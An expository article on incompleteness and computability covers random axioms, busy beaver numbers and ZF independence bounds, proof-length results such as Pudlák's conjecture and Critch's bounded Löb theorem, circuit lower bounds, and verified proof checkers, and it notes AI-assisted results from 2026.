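An easy way to get a new axiom for PA is to toss a coin n times, record the results as a string x, and add "K(x) ≥ n − 1000". The probability that this axiom is false is less than 2^−1000, and if n is large enough, PA cannot prove it. But Bienvenu and colleagues showed that such axioms do not help settle any question chosen in advance.

Suppose that, for at least a 2^−1000 share of the possible strings x, PA can prove a sentence φ when given the new axiom that x has complexity of at least n − 1000. Then PA alone proves that φ is true if any of these strings has that complexity. PA also proves, by counting, that less than a 2^−1000 share of all the possible strings have lower complexity, so at least one of these strings is complex enough. PA therefore proves φ without the new axiom.

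The random axioms may still make proofs much shorter, because the argument just given has to combine a proof for each of a huge number of strings. If one could always remove such axioms with only a polynomial increase in proof length, then NP would equal PSPACE. Every problem solvable with polynomial memory would then have answers that a program can check in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt.

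Choosing the strings deliberately gives a very different result. Let rₙ be the first string of length n, in alphabetical order, whose complexity is at least n. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that adding the single axiom "K(rₙ) ≥ n" to PA lets it prove every true Π1 sentence of complexity up to about n. The complexity of a Π1 sentence is roughly the length of a program that searches for a counterexample to it.

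1. All the strings of length n that come before rₙ have programs shorter than n bits. PA can find these programs by running all short programs for long enough. Let B be the number of steps this takes.
2. Any program a little shorter than n bits that halts at all must halt within B steps. If one halted later, its running time would allow us to identify rₙ, and we could print rₙ with fewer than n bits.
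3. PA can carry out this reasoning. To prove that such a program never halts, it only has to run the program for B steps.
4. Every Π1 sentence is equivalent to the statement that some program never halts, namely the one that looks for a counterexample.

Adding such an axiom for every n therefore makes every true Π1 sentence provable, including Con(PA) and Con(ZF) if these are true. But writing down the axioms requires knowing which string is rₙ, and no program can compute this for every n. Turing's ordinal notations raised a similar difficulty.

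For most other strings the axioms are weak. If PA does not prove φ, one can add "K(x) ≥ n − c" for at least a 1 − 2^−c share of the strings x of every length n without making φ provable. Even for the strings rₙ, the slightly less precise axioms "K(rₙ) ≥ n − c · log n" for all n do not prove every true Π1 sentence, for a suitable constant c.

Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, concludes that these results do not vindicate Chaitin's interpretation. Porter suggests that the theorem instead reveals a trade-off: if we define randomness strictly enough, we can no longer certify that a particular string is random.

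### What remains provable about complex strings

Chaitin's theorem still allows T to prove other facts about a complex string. If a program can decide whether any given string has a property, T can prove whether the string has it. For the 20,000 coin tosses, T can prove how many came up heads, where the longest run of tails begins and whether the string passes a given statistical test.

The string may also be the text of a program. For example, a program that prints 0 and halts could include a comment containing 20,000 random bits, which the computer ignores. The text is almost certainly too complex for T to prove its complexity, but T can easily prove that the program prints 0 and halts.

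Lower bounds on complexity also become provable if one limits the running time. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. To prove that K^t(x) > L, one runs every program of at most L bits for t steps and confirms that none prints x. This search always finishes, so T proves every true statement of this kind. A computer can manage the search for L = 20 and t = 1,000,000, which involves about two million programs and two trillion steps in total. For L = 10,100, the proof still exists, but the search is far too long to carry out.

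*Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) approximates K(x) from above by running programs for a limited number of steps. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. As t increases, K^t(x) can only fall or stay the same, and it eventually reaches K(x), but no program can determine in general when this has happened. K^t(x) can also be far larger than K(x). Let L be a million, let t be 10^100, and let x be the first string for which K^t(x) > L. A short program can find x by exhaustive search and print it, so K(x) is small, but that program needs more than 10^100 steps.

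## How small a program set theory cannot settle

To get an unprovable sentence from Chaitin's theorem, one has to toss coins to choose a string. For ZF, one can instead write an explicit program that runs forever, although ZF cannot prove this if ZF is consistent. Since 2015, programmers and mathematicians have been trying to make this program as small as possible.

A program's size here is the number of states it has when written as a Turing machine. The machine moves along an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step it is in one of n states. For each state and each symbol on the current square, a table gives either the symbol to write, the direction to move (one square left or right) and the next state, or an instruction to halt. The table has 2n entries with 4n + 1 options each, so there are (4n + 1)^(2n) machines with n states, or 6,561 for n = 2.

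### The busy beaver function

When started on a tape of zeros, some n-state machines halt and the others run forever. The busy beaver number BB(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. For example, one two-state machine starts in state A, where it writes 1, moves right if it read 0 and left if it read 1, and enters state B. In state B, it halts if it reads 1, and otherwise writes 1, moves left and returns to A. It halts at its sixth step, and no two-state machine that halts takes longer, so BB(2) = 6.

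If an n-state machine is still running after BB(n) steps, it will never halt. A program that computed BB(n) for every n, or even an upper bound for it, would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Lower bounds are easier to prove. "BB(n) ≥ k" is a Σ1 sentence, so ZF proves it whenever it is true, by tracing an n-state machine that halts after at least k steps. "BB(n) ≤ k" is Π1, because it means that every n-state machine that runs for more than k steps runs forever.

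### A machine that searches for a contradiction

Let M be a Turing machine that lists all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1, and let N be its number of states. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), Aaronson shows that if ZF is sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n ≥ N. The argument still works if we assume only that ZF is consistent.

1. Since ZF is consistent, M runs forever. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove this.
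2. Suppose that ZF proved "BB(n) = k" for some n ≥ N and some number k.
3. ZF can also prove, by calculation, that M is still running after k steps.
4. ZF would then prove that M never halts, which contradicts step 1.

ZF proves that BB(N) is some number, and it can refute every wrong value k. If k is too small, a proof in ZF can trace the record-holding machine until it halts, after more than k steps. If k is too large, a proof can trace every N-state machine for k steps and show that none halts at exactly step k. But ZF cannot prove that M never halts, because in some models of ZF, M halts after a nonstandard number of steps. In those models BB(N) is nonstandard too.

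Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference, because a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield implies that whenever ZFC proves that a machine runs forever, ZF proves it too.

### From 340,943 states to 215

Adam Yedidia gave the first explicit bound in an MIT thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015). His machine had 340,943 states. By May 2016 he and Aaronson had reduced this to 7,910. Aaronson explained the methods in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*.

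They estimated that a direct search for a contradiction in ZFC would need millions of states, so they used a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, which is simpler to test. They wrote the test in Laconic, a programming language that Yedidia had designed to produce small Turing machines. The machine writes a compact program onto the tape and then interprets it, rather than having the whole test built into its table. This made the machine roughly ten times smaller, even though the interpreter takes about 4,000 states. They also found a way to write the program onto the tape using fewer states. The obvious way uses one state per bit, but every table entry names a next state, and in a machine with 1,000 states that choice can encode about ten bits. Using this encoding made the machine up to five times smaller again.

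The 7,910-state machine runs forever if a theory stronger than ZFC is consistent, but this claim depends on a result for which Friedman has not published a proof. Stefan O'Rear removed this dependence within weeks by improving the compiler and having the machine search directly for a contradiction in ZF. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the later history, based mostly on Aaronson's announcements and the machine makers' own reports.

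| States | Date | Maker | Formal proof listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none |
| 1,919, then 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none |
| 643, then 636 | July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none |
| 588, 549, then 432 | July and August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none |
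| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

In early November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki still listed 215 as the record for ZF.

Some of the later savings came from another new compiler, written by Wade, and others from choosing simpler axioms. Instead of ZF, the machine can search for a contradiction in any system S for which ZF can prove "if S is consistent, then ZF is consistent". If ZF proved that this search never ends, it would prove Con(S) and therefore Con(ZF). So S works as well as ZF, and shorter axioms allow a smaller machine. Wade's 432-state machine omits the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that are members of themselves. Glazer's 230-state machine uses a theory that, according to a post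 by theHigherGeometer (2026), appears to have only one axiom schema, a pattern that yields infinitely many axioms.

The formal proofs matter because a compiler error could produce a small machine that does the wrong thing. Running the machine would be unlikely to reveal the error, since Laconic's machines are extremely slow. Aaronson reports that one of them, which tests whether every perfect square is less than 5, ran for more than an hour before it reached the counterexample 9.

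The number 215 also depends on using Turing machines as the programming language, much as Chaitin's constant depends on the language used to measure complexity. Aaronson uses Turing machines because their definition is old and fixed, so nobody can have adjusted it to get a small number. The machines also start on a blank tape, so nobody can hide part of the program in the input.

### Five states

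The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In effect, it starts with x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x according to its remainder on division by 3:

- if the remainder is 0, the next number is (5x + 18)/3
- if the remainder is 1, the next number is (5x + 22)/3
- if the remainder is 2, the machine halts.

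The sequence is 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which has remainder 2.

Proving that BB(5) = 47,176,870 requires showing that every five-state machine that runs for more steps than this runs forever. An online collaboration, mostly of non-academics, completed such a proof in Rocq in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in table entries that they never use. The proof fills in each table entry only when the machine first needs it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to classify.

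A computer can run the halting machines to the end. For most of the others, programs called deciders find a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it, so the machine never halts. The Rocq proof establishes that the deciders are correct and runs them. Thirteen machines required individual proofs. One of these falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

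Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, so a proof in Rocq doesn't guarantee one in ZF. But BusyBeaverWiki notes that this proof uses no methods that ZF could not formalize. Its only added axiom is that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, which is true in set theory. The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, and the translation was complete by the end of the month (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026).

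### Six states

The record-holding six-state machine halts after so many steps that the number wouldn't fit in the universe even if written as a tower of powers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*. But the main obstacle to determining BB(6) is Antihydra, a machine that probably never halts. It starts with x = 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even and with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if, at any point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared.

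The collaboration has followed the sequence far enough that, if the numbers behave like random ones, the chance of this ever happening is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. But nobody has proved that it never happens. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace odd x with 3x + 1. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* concludes that finding BB(6) requires solving a problem of this type.

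Blanchard and colleagues had about 1,214 six-state machines left to settle in 2025, and predicted that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). They presented this as continuing a tradition of such predictions. Radó called the four-state case hopeless in 1963. Allen Brady later settled it, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5). BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that the collaboration settled more six-state machines than usual in September 2026, largely because of AI solvers.

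A larger machine can be easier to settle than a smaller one. Yuri Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge's Lean proof of the hypothesis, announced in November 2026, shows that this machine runs forever, whereas ZF, if consistent, cannot prove that the 215-state machine does.

### Where the true thresholds might be

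Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF does not prove the value of BB(20) and that PA does not prove the value of BB(10). His two reasons were that people had only recently started looking for small machines and were still making rapid progress, and that machines with five or six states already lead to problems like Collatz. After new lower bounds on BB(6), Aaronson (2025) suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the threshold for ZFC might even be 7, 8 or 9. When a reader asked why, he replied that he had no idea, but that it seemed right to lower his earlier estimate.

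The fall from 748 to 215 supports Aaronson's first reason, although 215 is still far above 20. The new lower bounds on BB(6) are weaker evidence, because they come from machines that halt, and ZF can prove that any halting machine halts, however long it runs. But they show that six states are enough for very complicated behaviour, which makes it more plausible that some small machine runs forever and ZF cannot prove it. Refuting the conjecture about ZF would require showing that ZF proves the value of BB(20), presumably by finding that value. Aaronson considers this astronomically harder than settling whether P equals NP.

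### Unprovable in which system?

If a machine halts, ZF can prove that it does. So if ZF cannot settle whether a machine halts, the machine runs forever, and anyone who proves that ZF cannot settle whether Antihydra halts also proves that it never halts. Such a proof would need an assumption beyond ZF, because ZF, if consistent, cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in ZF.

Adding Con(ZF) to ZF is enough to prove that the 215-state machine runs forever, but that doesn't determine BB(215), because there are many other machines with 215 states. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that searches for a contradiction in a stronger system, ZFC with an added axiom about very large infinite sets called subtle cardinals. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(493).

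A smaller machine, with 192 states, appeared on 16 November 2026. It halts if and only if a different set theory, New Foundations (NF), is inconsistent, so it does not improve the bound for ZF. A user called svennik-alt-account found it with GPT-6 Astra, according to a report quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). NF, which the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, has a set of all sets and avoids the known paradoxes by restricting which formulas define sets.

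The machine came with a new argument that a weaker variant of NF can interpret NF, and Claude converted this argument into a Lean proof. The variant allows objects that have no members but differ from the empty set, and it includes an axiom of infinity. It is consistent if a certain fragment of ZFC is, and ZF proves that this fragment is consistent. ZF therefore proves that NF is consistent and that the 192-state machine runs forever.

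PA cannot prove Con(NF). NF can interpret PA, so if PA proved Con(NF), it would also prove Con(PA). Because of the new machine, PA therefore cannot prove the value of BB(192) if NF is consistent. The best earlier bound for PA was the 215-state bound for ZF, which had improved on a 372-state machine that House built specifically for PA.

The values of BB(n) can also serve as axioms. Suppose T is a consistent system and some n-state machine halts if and only if T is inconsistent. Let b be the true value of BB(n). Oscar Cunningham pointed out to Aaronson that PA with the added axiom "BB(n) = b" proves Con(T). PA can verify by calculation that the machine is still running after b steps, and the axiom implies that any n-state machine still running then will never halt. The true values of BB(215) and BB(493) would thus allow PA to prove the consistency of ZF and of ZFC with subtle cardinals, respectively,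 if these systems are consistent.

For every consistent system whose axioms a program can list, there is some n for which the true value of BB(n) works in this way. But no program can compute BB(n) for every n. Establishing the value of BB(215) would also require establishing that the 215-state machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent.

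## Running times and proof lengths that a system can certify

A system can prove that a program halts on every input and still be unable to prove that it halts quickly. In *Independence results in computer science* (1976), Hartmanis and Hopcroft used this kind of limit to suggest that major unsolved problems about computation may have no solution in formal mathematics. Consider a program P that does the following on an n-bit input.

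1. It goes through the first n texts in order of length and checks whether any of them is a proof of 0 = 1 in T.
2. If it finds none, it prints 0 and halts.
3. If it finds one, it counts to 2^n, prints 0 and halts.

The first n texts have at most about log n symbols each, so for large n the search takes fewer than n² steps. If T is consistent, P never reaches the third step and is always fast.

But T cannot prove that P takes at most n² steps for all large n. T does prove that if text number k is a proof of 0 = 1, then P takes at least 2^n steps for every n ≥ k. Since 2^n eventually exceeds n², a proof in T of the n² bound would give a proof in T that no such text exists, which is Con(T). By the second incompleteness theorem, T would then be inconsistent. The same argument works for any other polynomial in place of n².

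T can prove that P always prints 0, and so that P has the same output as a program that prints 0 immediately, which T can easily prove is fast. The limit therefore applies to P as written, not to the function it computes.

If a program in fact takes at most n^c steps, one can also add a clock that stops it after n^c steps, and T can prove that the new program runs in polynomial time. T may be unable to prove that the clock never stops the program too early. Still, every problem that has a polynomial-time program has one that T can prove runs in polynomial time.

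### The same trick applied to P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Whether the two are equal is the best-known question in complexity theory. In a variant of this question, programs can use an oracle, a fixed set in which they can test membership in one step. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that P = NP with some computable oracles and P ≠ NP with others.

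Hartmanis and Hopcroft built an oracle for which T cannot settle whether P = NP. A program M defines the oracle, and the diagonal lemma lets M refer to itself. On an input of n bits, M searches the first n texts for a proof in T that P = NP or P ≠ NP with M's oracle. If it finds a proof that they are equal, it answers like an oracle that makes them different, and vice versa. If it finds neither, it answers no. A proof either way would therefore make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, M always answers no and its oracle is the empty set. An empty oracle doesn't help any program, so the question about M's oracle is the same as the ordinary question of whether P = NP, but T cannot prove that the oracle is empty.

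This gives no reason to think T cannot settle P versus NP in its usual form, because the difficulty comes from M's search for proofs. DeMillo and Lipton also studied whether theories of arithmetic can settle such questions, and saw little evidence that the questions were more than hard combinatorial problems.

For some programs that always halt, T cannot prove any limit on the running time. Suppose a program, given n, searches the first n texts for proofs in T that some program halts on every input. It runs each program it finds on n, then halts. If T is Σ1-sound, all these runs end, so the searching program always halts. But T cannot prove this. If it could, the searching program would find the proof once n was large enough, and would then keep running itself on the same n forever. *On the existence of hidden machines in computational time hierarchies* (Abrahão, Wehmuth and Ziviani, 2020)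 shows that there is an infinite hierarchy of time complexity classes containing functions that a given system cannot place in any such class.

### New axioms and shorter proofs

Even when T proves a sentence, the shortest proof may be too long to write down. Let □[n]φ mean that φ has a proof in T with at most n symbols. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Gₙ equivalent to ¬□[n]Gₙ. If Gₙ had a proof with at most n symbols, T would prove □[n]Gₙ by calculation, and so would also prove ¬Gₙ. So if T is consistent, Gₙ is true and all its proofs have more than n symbols. T does prove Gₙ, since every text of up to n symbols can be checked by a calculation in T.

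With Con(T) as an extra axiom, a single argument proves Gₙ for every n. Proving the sentence for n = 10^100 takes only a few more lines containing that number. The whole proof would fit easily on a computer, whereas the shortest proof in T has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) uses similar reasoning to prove a "Proof Hierarchy Theorem". This is a proof-length counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem, the result that programs can solve more problems if they have more time.

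In 1936, Gödel stated that moving from a system about numbers to one that also has sets of numbers shortens the proofs of some theorems by more than any given computable function. He measured proof length in lines, not symbols. He gave no proof of the result, but Samuel Buss published one in 1994.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that every new axiom greatly shortens the proofs of some existing theorems. Let T be a consistent system containing Q, and let φ be any sentence that T does not prove. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of some length m in T + φ but no proof of length f(m) or less in T. To prove this, suppose some increasing function f is an exception.

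1. For any sentence σ, T + φ proves "φ or σ" in a couple of lines, because φ is an axiom. Let m be the length of this proof.
2. If T also proves "φ or σ", then by the supposition it has a proof with at most f(m) symbols. A program could check all texts up to this length and so find out whether T proves "φ or σ".
3. T proves "φ or σ" exactly when T + ¬φ proves σ. The program could therefore decide which sentences are theorems of T + ¬φ.
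4. T + ¬φ is consistent, because T does not prove φ. But no program can decide the theorems of a consistent system containing Q. If one could, it would provide the "guesser" that the proof of Rosser's theorem shows to be impossible.

The theorem does not imply that a new axiom φ shortens proofs that mathematicians care about. The argument uses sentences of the form "φ or σ", which nobody would bother to prove if φ were an axiom.

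### Consistency up to a given length

Let Con(T, n) be the sentence "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols". For each n, a consistent T has a proof of Con(T, n) that checks every text of up to n symbols, but the number of such texts grows exponentially with n.

Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that polynomially many symbols are enough. For PA, the method resembles the proof of Mostowski's theorem. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, and PA can define truth for those formulas using a formula of length polynomial in n.

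Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and later Pudlák independently proved a lower bound: for some constant ε > 0, every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. This follows from the sentences Gₙ. If Gₙ had a proof with at most n symbols, T could verify that proof in at most n^c symbols, for some constant c, and so derive a contradiction of about that length. T therefore has a short proof that Con(T, n^c) implies Gₙ. Since every proof of Gₙ has more than n symbols, every proof of Con(T, n^c) must have nearly that many too. For many systems with finitely many axioms, Pudlák later showed that the shortest proof of Con(T, n) has between n/(log n)² and n symbols, apart from constant factors.

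A machine with limited memory can only store proofs up to some length n, so Con(T, n) covers every proof of a contradiction that it could store. Gödel's theorem does not prevent T from proving this sentence. The truth definitions also let PA prove "if φ has a proof with at most n symbols, then φ" for any particular φ. But if n is 10^12, n/(log₂ n)² is about 600 million, so the proof of Con(T, n) may use a substantial part of the machine's memory. And like a proof of Con(T) in T, it could convince only someone who already trusts T. The stronger system T + Con(T) proves Con(T, n) using a fixed argument plus only about log n symbols, but then one has to trust the added axiom.

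The proofs may have to be much longer when T proves the bounded consistency, Con(S, n), of a stronger system S. Pudlák conjectured in 1986 that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(S, n) when S is T + Con(T). A weaker form of the conjecture is that for every consistent T there is some consistent S such that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(S, n).

Even the weaker form would imply that P ≠ NP, by a 1989 result of Jan Krajíček and Pudlák. Their result concerns the classes NE and coNE. A problem is in NE if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in exponential time, where the certificate may be exponentially long in the number of input bits. The class coNE is defined in the same way, with certificates for "no" answers.

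1. Ask whether S has a proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols. If the answer is yes, that proof is a certificate. Writing n takes only about log n bits, so a certificate of n symbols is exponentially long in the size of the input, and the problem belongs to NE.
2. Suppose that NE = coNE. Then "no" answers also have certificates, whose length is polynomial in n, and some program V checks them.
3. Add to PA the true axiom that V accepts only correct certificates. The resulting system can prove Con(S, n) for any consistent S by writing down a certificate and running V on it. These proofs have polynomial length, so the weaker conjecture is false.

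The weaker conjecture therefore implies that NE ≠ coNE, and hence that P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make NE and coNE equal. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP was still open, so nobody had published a proof of either form of Pudlák's conjecture by then.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ. A machine that relies only on short proofs might seem to avoid this limit, since T can prove □[n]φ → φ for any fixed n. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that the limit returns when one proof has to cover every length. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

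if T proves □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for all k, then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The theorem requires that T can represent every computable function, write the number k with about log k symbols, and introduce abbreviations within proofs. How fast f must grow depends on a function E, which bounds the length of T's proof that another proof exists. If φ has a proof of k symbols, T must be able to prove □[k]φ in at most E(k) symbols. T must also prove □[k]φ → □[E(k)]□[k]φ. These are bounded versions of the derivability conditions D1 and D3. f must grow faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical theorem provers, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

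The proof follows Löb's while keeping track of the lengths.

1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k).
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols. T can prove that this proof exists with at most E(g(k)) symbols. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k), which has fewer than f(k) symbols if k is large.
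3. By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) follows. T has therefore proved □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k, and this is equivalent to ψ(k).
4. That is a single proof of fixed length. To obtain ψ(k) for a particular k, one adds about log k symbols. For large k the total is below g(k), so □[g(k)]ψ(k) holds, and p(k) follows from step 3.

This is compatible with T proving □[n]φ → φ for each separate n, because those proofs can get longer as n grows. If p(k) is the same sentence φ for every k, the hypothesis is equivalent to □φ → φ and the theorem reduces to Löb's. The theorem covers new cases when p(k) changes with k, such as statements about a program that searches for proofs of up to k symbols.

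Critch uses it to analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's text. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. When two copies of FairBot meet, it seems that each will search for a proof about the other, find none and defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all either got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

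Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy when both search up to k symbols". T proves □[k]p(k) → p(k) for all k, because FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof. By the theorem, T then proves p(k) for all large enough k. If T is consistent, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each provably cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. The theorem shows only that a threshold for k exists. It limits the length of proofs but not the time needed to find them, and searching all texts of up to k symbols takes time exponential in k.

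### Circuit lower bounds in weak arithmetics

Many attempts to prove P ≠ NP have sought lower bounds on circuit size. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input bits. The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. If P = NP, circuits of polynomial size can solve SAT, so proving that no such circuits exist would prove P ≠ NP.

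In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a bound of this type, VP ≠ VNP, for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. It concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, which is the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c > 0, which is more than any polynomial (Lance Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof is verified in Lean, but it does not give a bound for Boolean circuits, which may be much more powerful. Fortnow wrote that he does not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Aaronson feels that one "is not far" (quoted in Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, 2026).

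Logicians have used systems of bounded arithmetic to study how strong a system must be to prove lower bounds for Boolean circuits. One such system is Stephen Cook's PV, which formalises reasoning with polynomial-time functions. Unlike Willard's systems, these prove that any two numbers have a product, but they cannot prove that 2^n exists for every n. They are still strong enough for much of complexity theory. Alexander Razborov showed in 1995 that PV proves many of the circuit lower bounds known at the time.

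Razborov also showed that a related system cannot prove that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, if strong pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no reasonably small circuit can distinguish from a truly random string. A proof in Razborov's system of the lower bound would yield an efficient test that separates random functions from functions with small circuits, which would break the generator. Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* discusses this result.

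Most cryptographers accept the assumption about generators, but a well-known assumption about SAT, the exponential-time hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It stated that solving 3-SAT, in which each clause has three variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI found an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power n · log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. Razborov's result still stands because it needs generators that take about 2^(n^ε) steps to break, for some ε > 0, and the new algorithm is far too slow to rule those out.

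Ján Pich and Rahul Santhanam proved in 2021, without any such assumption, that PV cannot prove certain stronger lower bounds. These state that some NP problem is hard even to approximate for circuits of nearly exponential size that can also use certificates for "no" answers. If PV proved such a bound, the bound would be true because PV is sound, but one could turn the proof into circuits that violate it. PV might still prove P ≠ NP, which does not require so strong a bound.

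PA and ZF are much stronger than these systems, and nobody has shown that either fails to settle P versus NP. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi showed in 1992 that a proof by the usual methods that PA fails to settle it would have a surprising consequence. P ≠ NP means that every polynomial-time program fails to find satisfying values for some satisfiable formula. Let F(e) be the length of the shortest formula on which program number e fails. Suppose that F(e) never exceeds g(e), for some function g that PA proves is defined everywhere. Then "every program e fails on a formula of length at most g(e)" is a true Π1 sentence, and PA with this sentence added as an axiom proves P ≠ NP.

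The standard methods for showing that PA cannot prove a Π2 sentence, such as Goodstein's theorem, also show that PA could not prove it even with all true Π1 sentences added as axioms. If these methods worked for P ≠ NP, and P ≠ NP were true, then for every function g that PA can prove total, infinitely many polynomial-time programs p would solve SAT correctly on all inputs up to length g(p) before failing on a longer one. Some of these functions grow enormously fast, so SAT would be almost as easy as if P equalled NP.

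## Proof checkers verified inside proof assistants

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is 17.4 million lines long. That is too much for anyone to read, so mathematicians rely on the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks every proof. The kernel's approval shows that a theorem is true only under three conditions:

- The kernel's code implements Lean's logic correctly, so that every text it accepts really is a proof.
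- The logic is consistent and, for theorems that are not Π1, also sound.
- The formal statement means what its readers think it means.

Gödel's second theorem bears only on the consistency of the logic. It does not stop Lean from proving that a program accepts only genuine proofs, which is an ordinary theorem about a program. It also does not concern the meaning of a formal statement, which depends on an informal idea outside any formal system. But people usually want to know that a kernel never accepts a proof of a contradiction, which requires both correct code and a consistent logic. If Lean proved this about a kernel, and also proved that the kernel accepts every genuine proof, it would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

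One way to avoid this is to verify a checker that accepts fewer proofs. In the extreme case, a checker that rejects everything is trivially sound. Another way is to add an assumption that the system itself cannot prove.

### HOL Light, Milawa, Candle and MetaRocq

John Harrison tried both approaches in 2006 with HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has about 400 lines of code. Its logic, higher-order logic, includes an axiom that there are infinitely many objects. Without this axiom, the logic needs only finite collections, and HOL Light can build a model of it from the natural numbers, so Harrison proved the weaker logic consistent without any new assumption. A model of the full logic has to contain the natural numbers, their subsets, the sets of those subsets and so on, and HOL Light cannot construct a collection large enough to hold them all. To prove the full logic consistent, Harrison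 added an axiom that such a collection exists. He verified a detailed description of the kernel that left out its treatment of definitions.

Jared Davis's Milawa (2009) starts with a small, slow proof checker and replaces it in stages with more capable ones. To install a new checker, the user proves with the current one that every formula the new checker accepts has a proof in the original logic. This requires no new axiom, because it doesn't show that the original logic is consistent. Löb's theorem is no obstacle either, since Milawa never has to prove "if φ is provable, then φ". Magnus Myreen and Davis later used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that the original logic is sound and that Milawa's machine code implements it. Their result relies on HOL4's stronger logic and on a mathematical description of the processor.

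Candle (2022) is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Its developers proved in HOL4 that the compiled program outputs only valid theorems of higher-order logic. HOL4 has essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so it cannot prove that this logic has a model. The theorem therefore assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) calls Candle the ultimate choice for people who care most about soundness.

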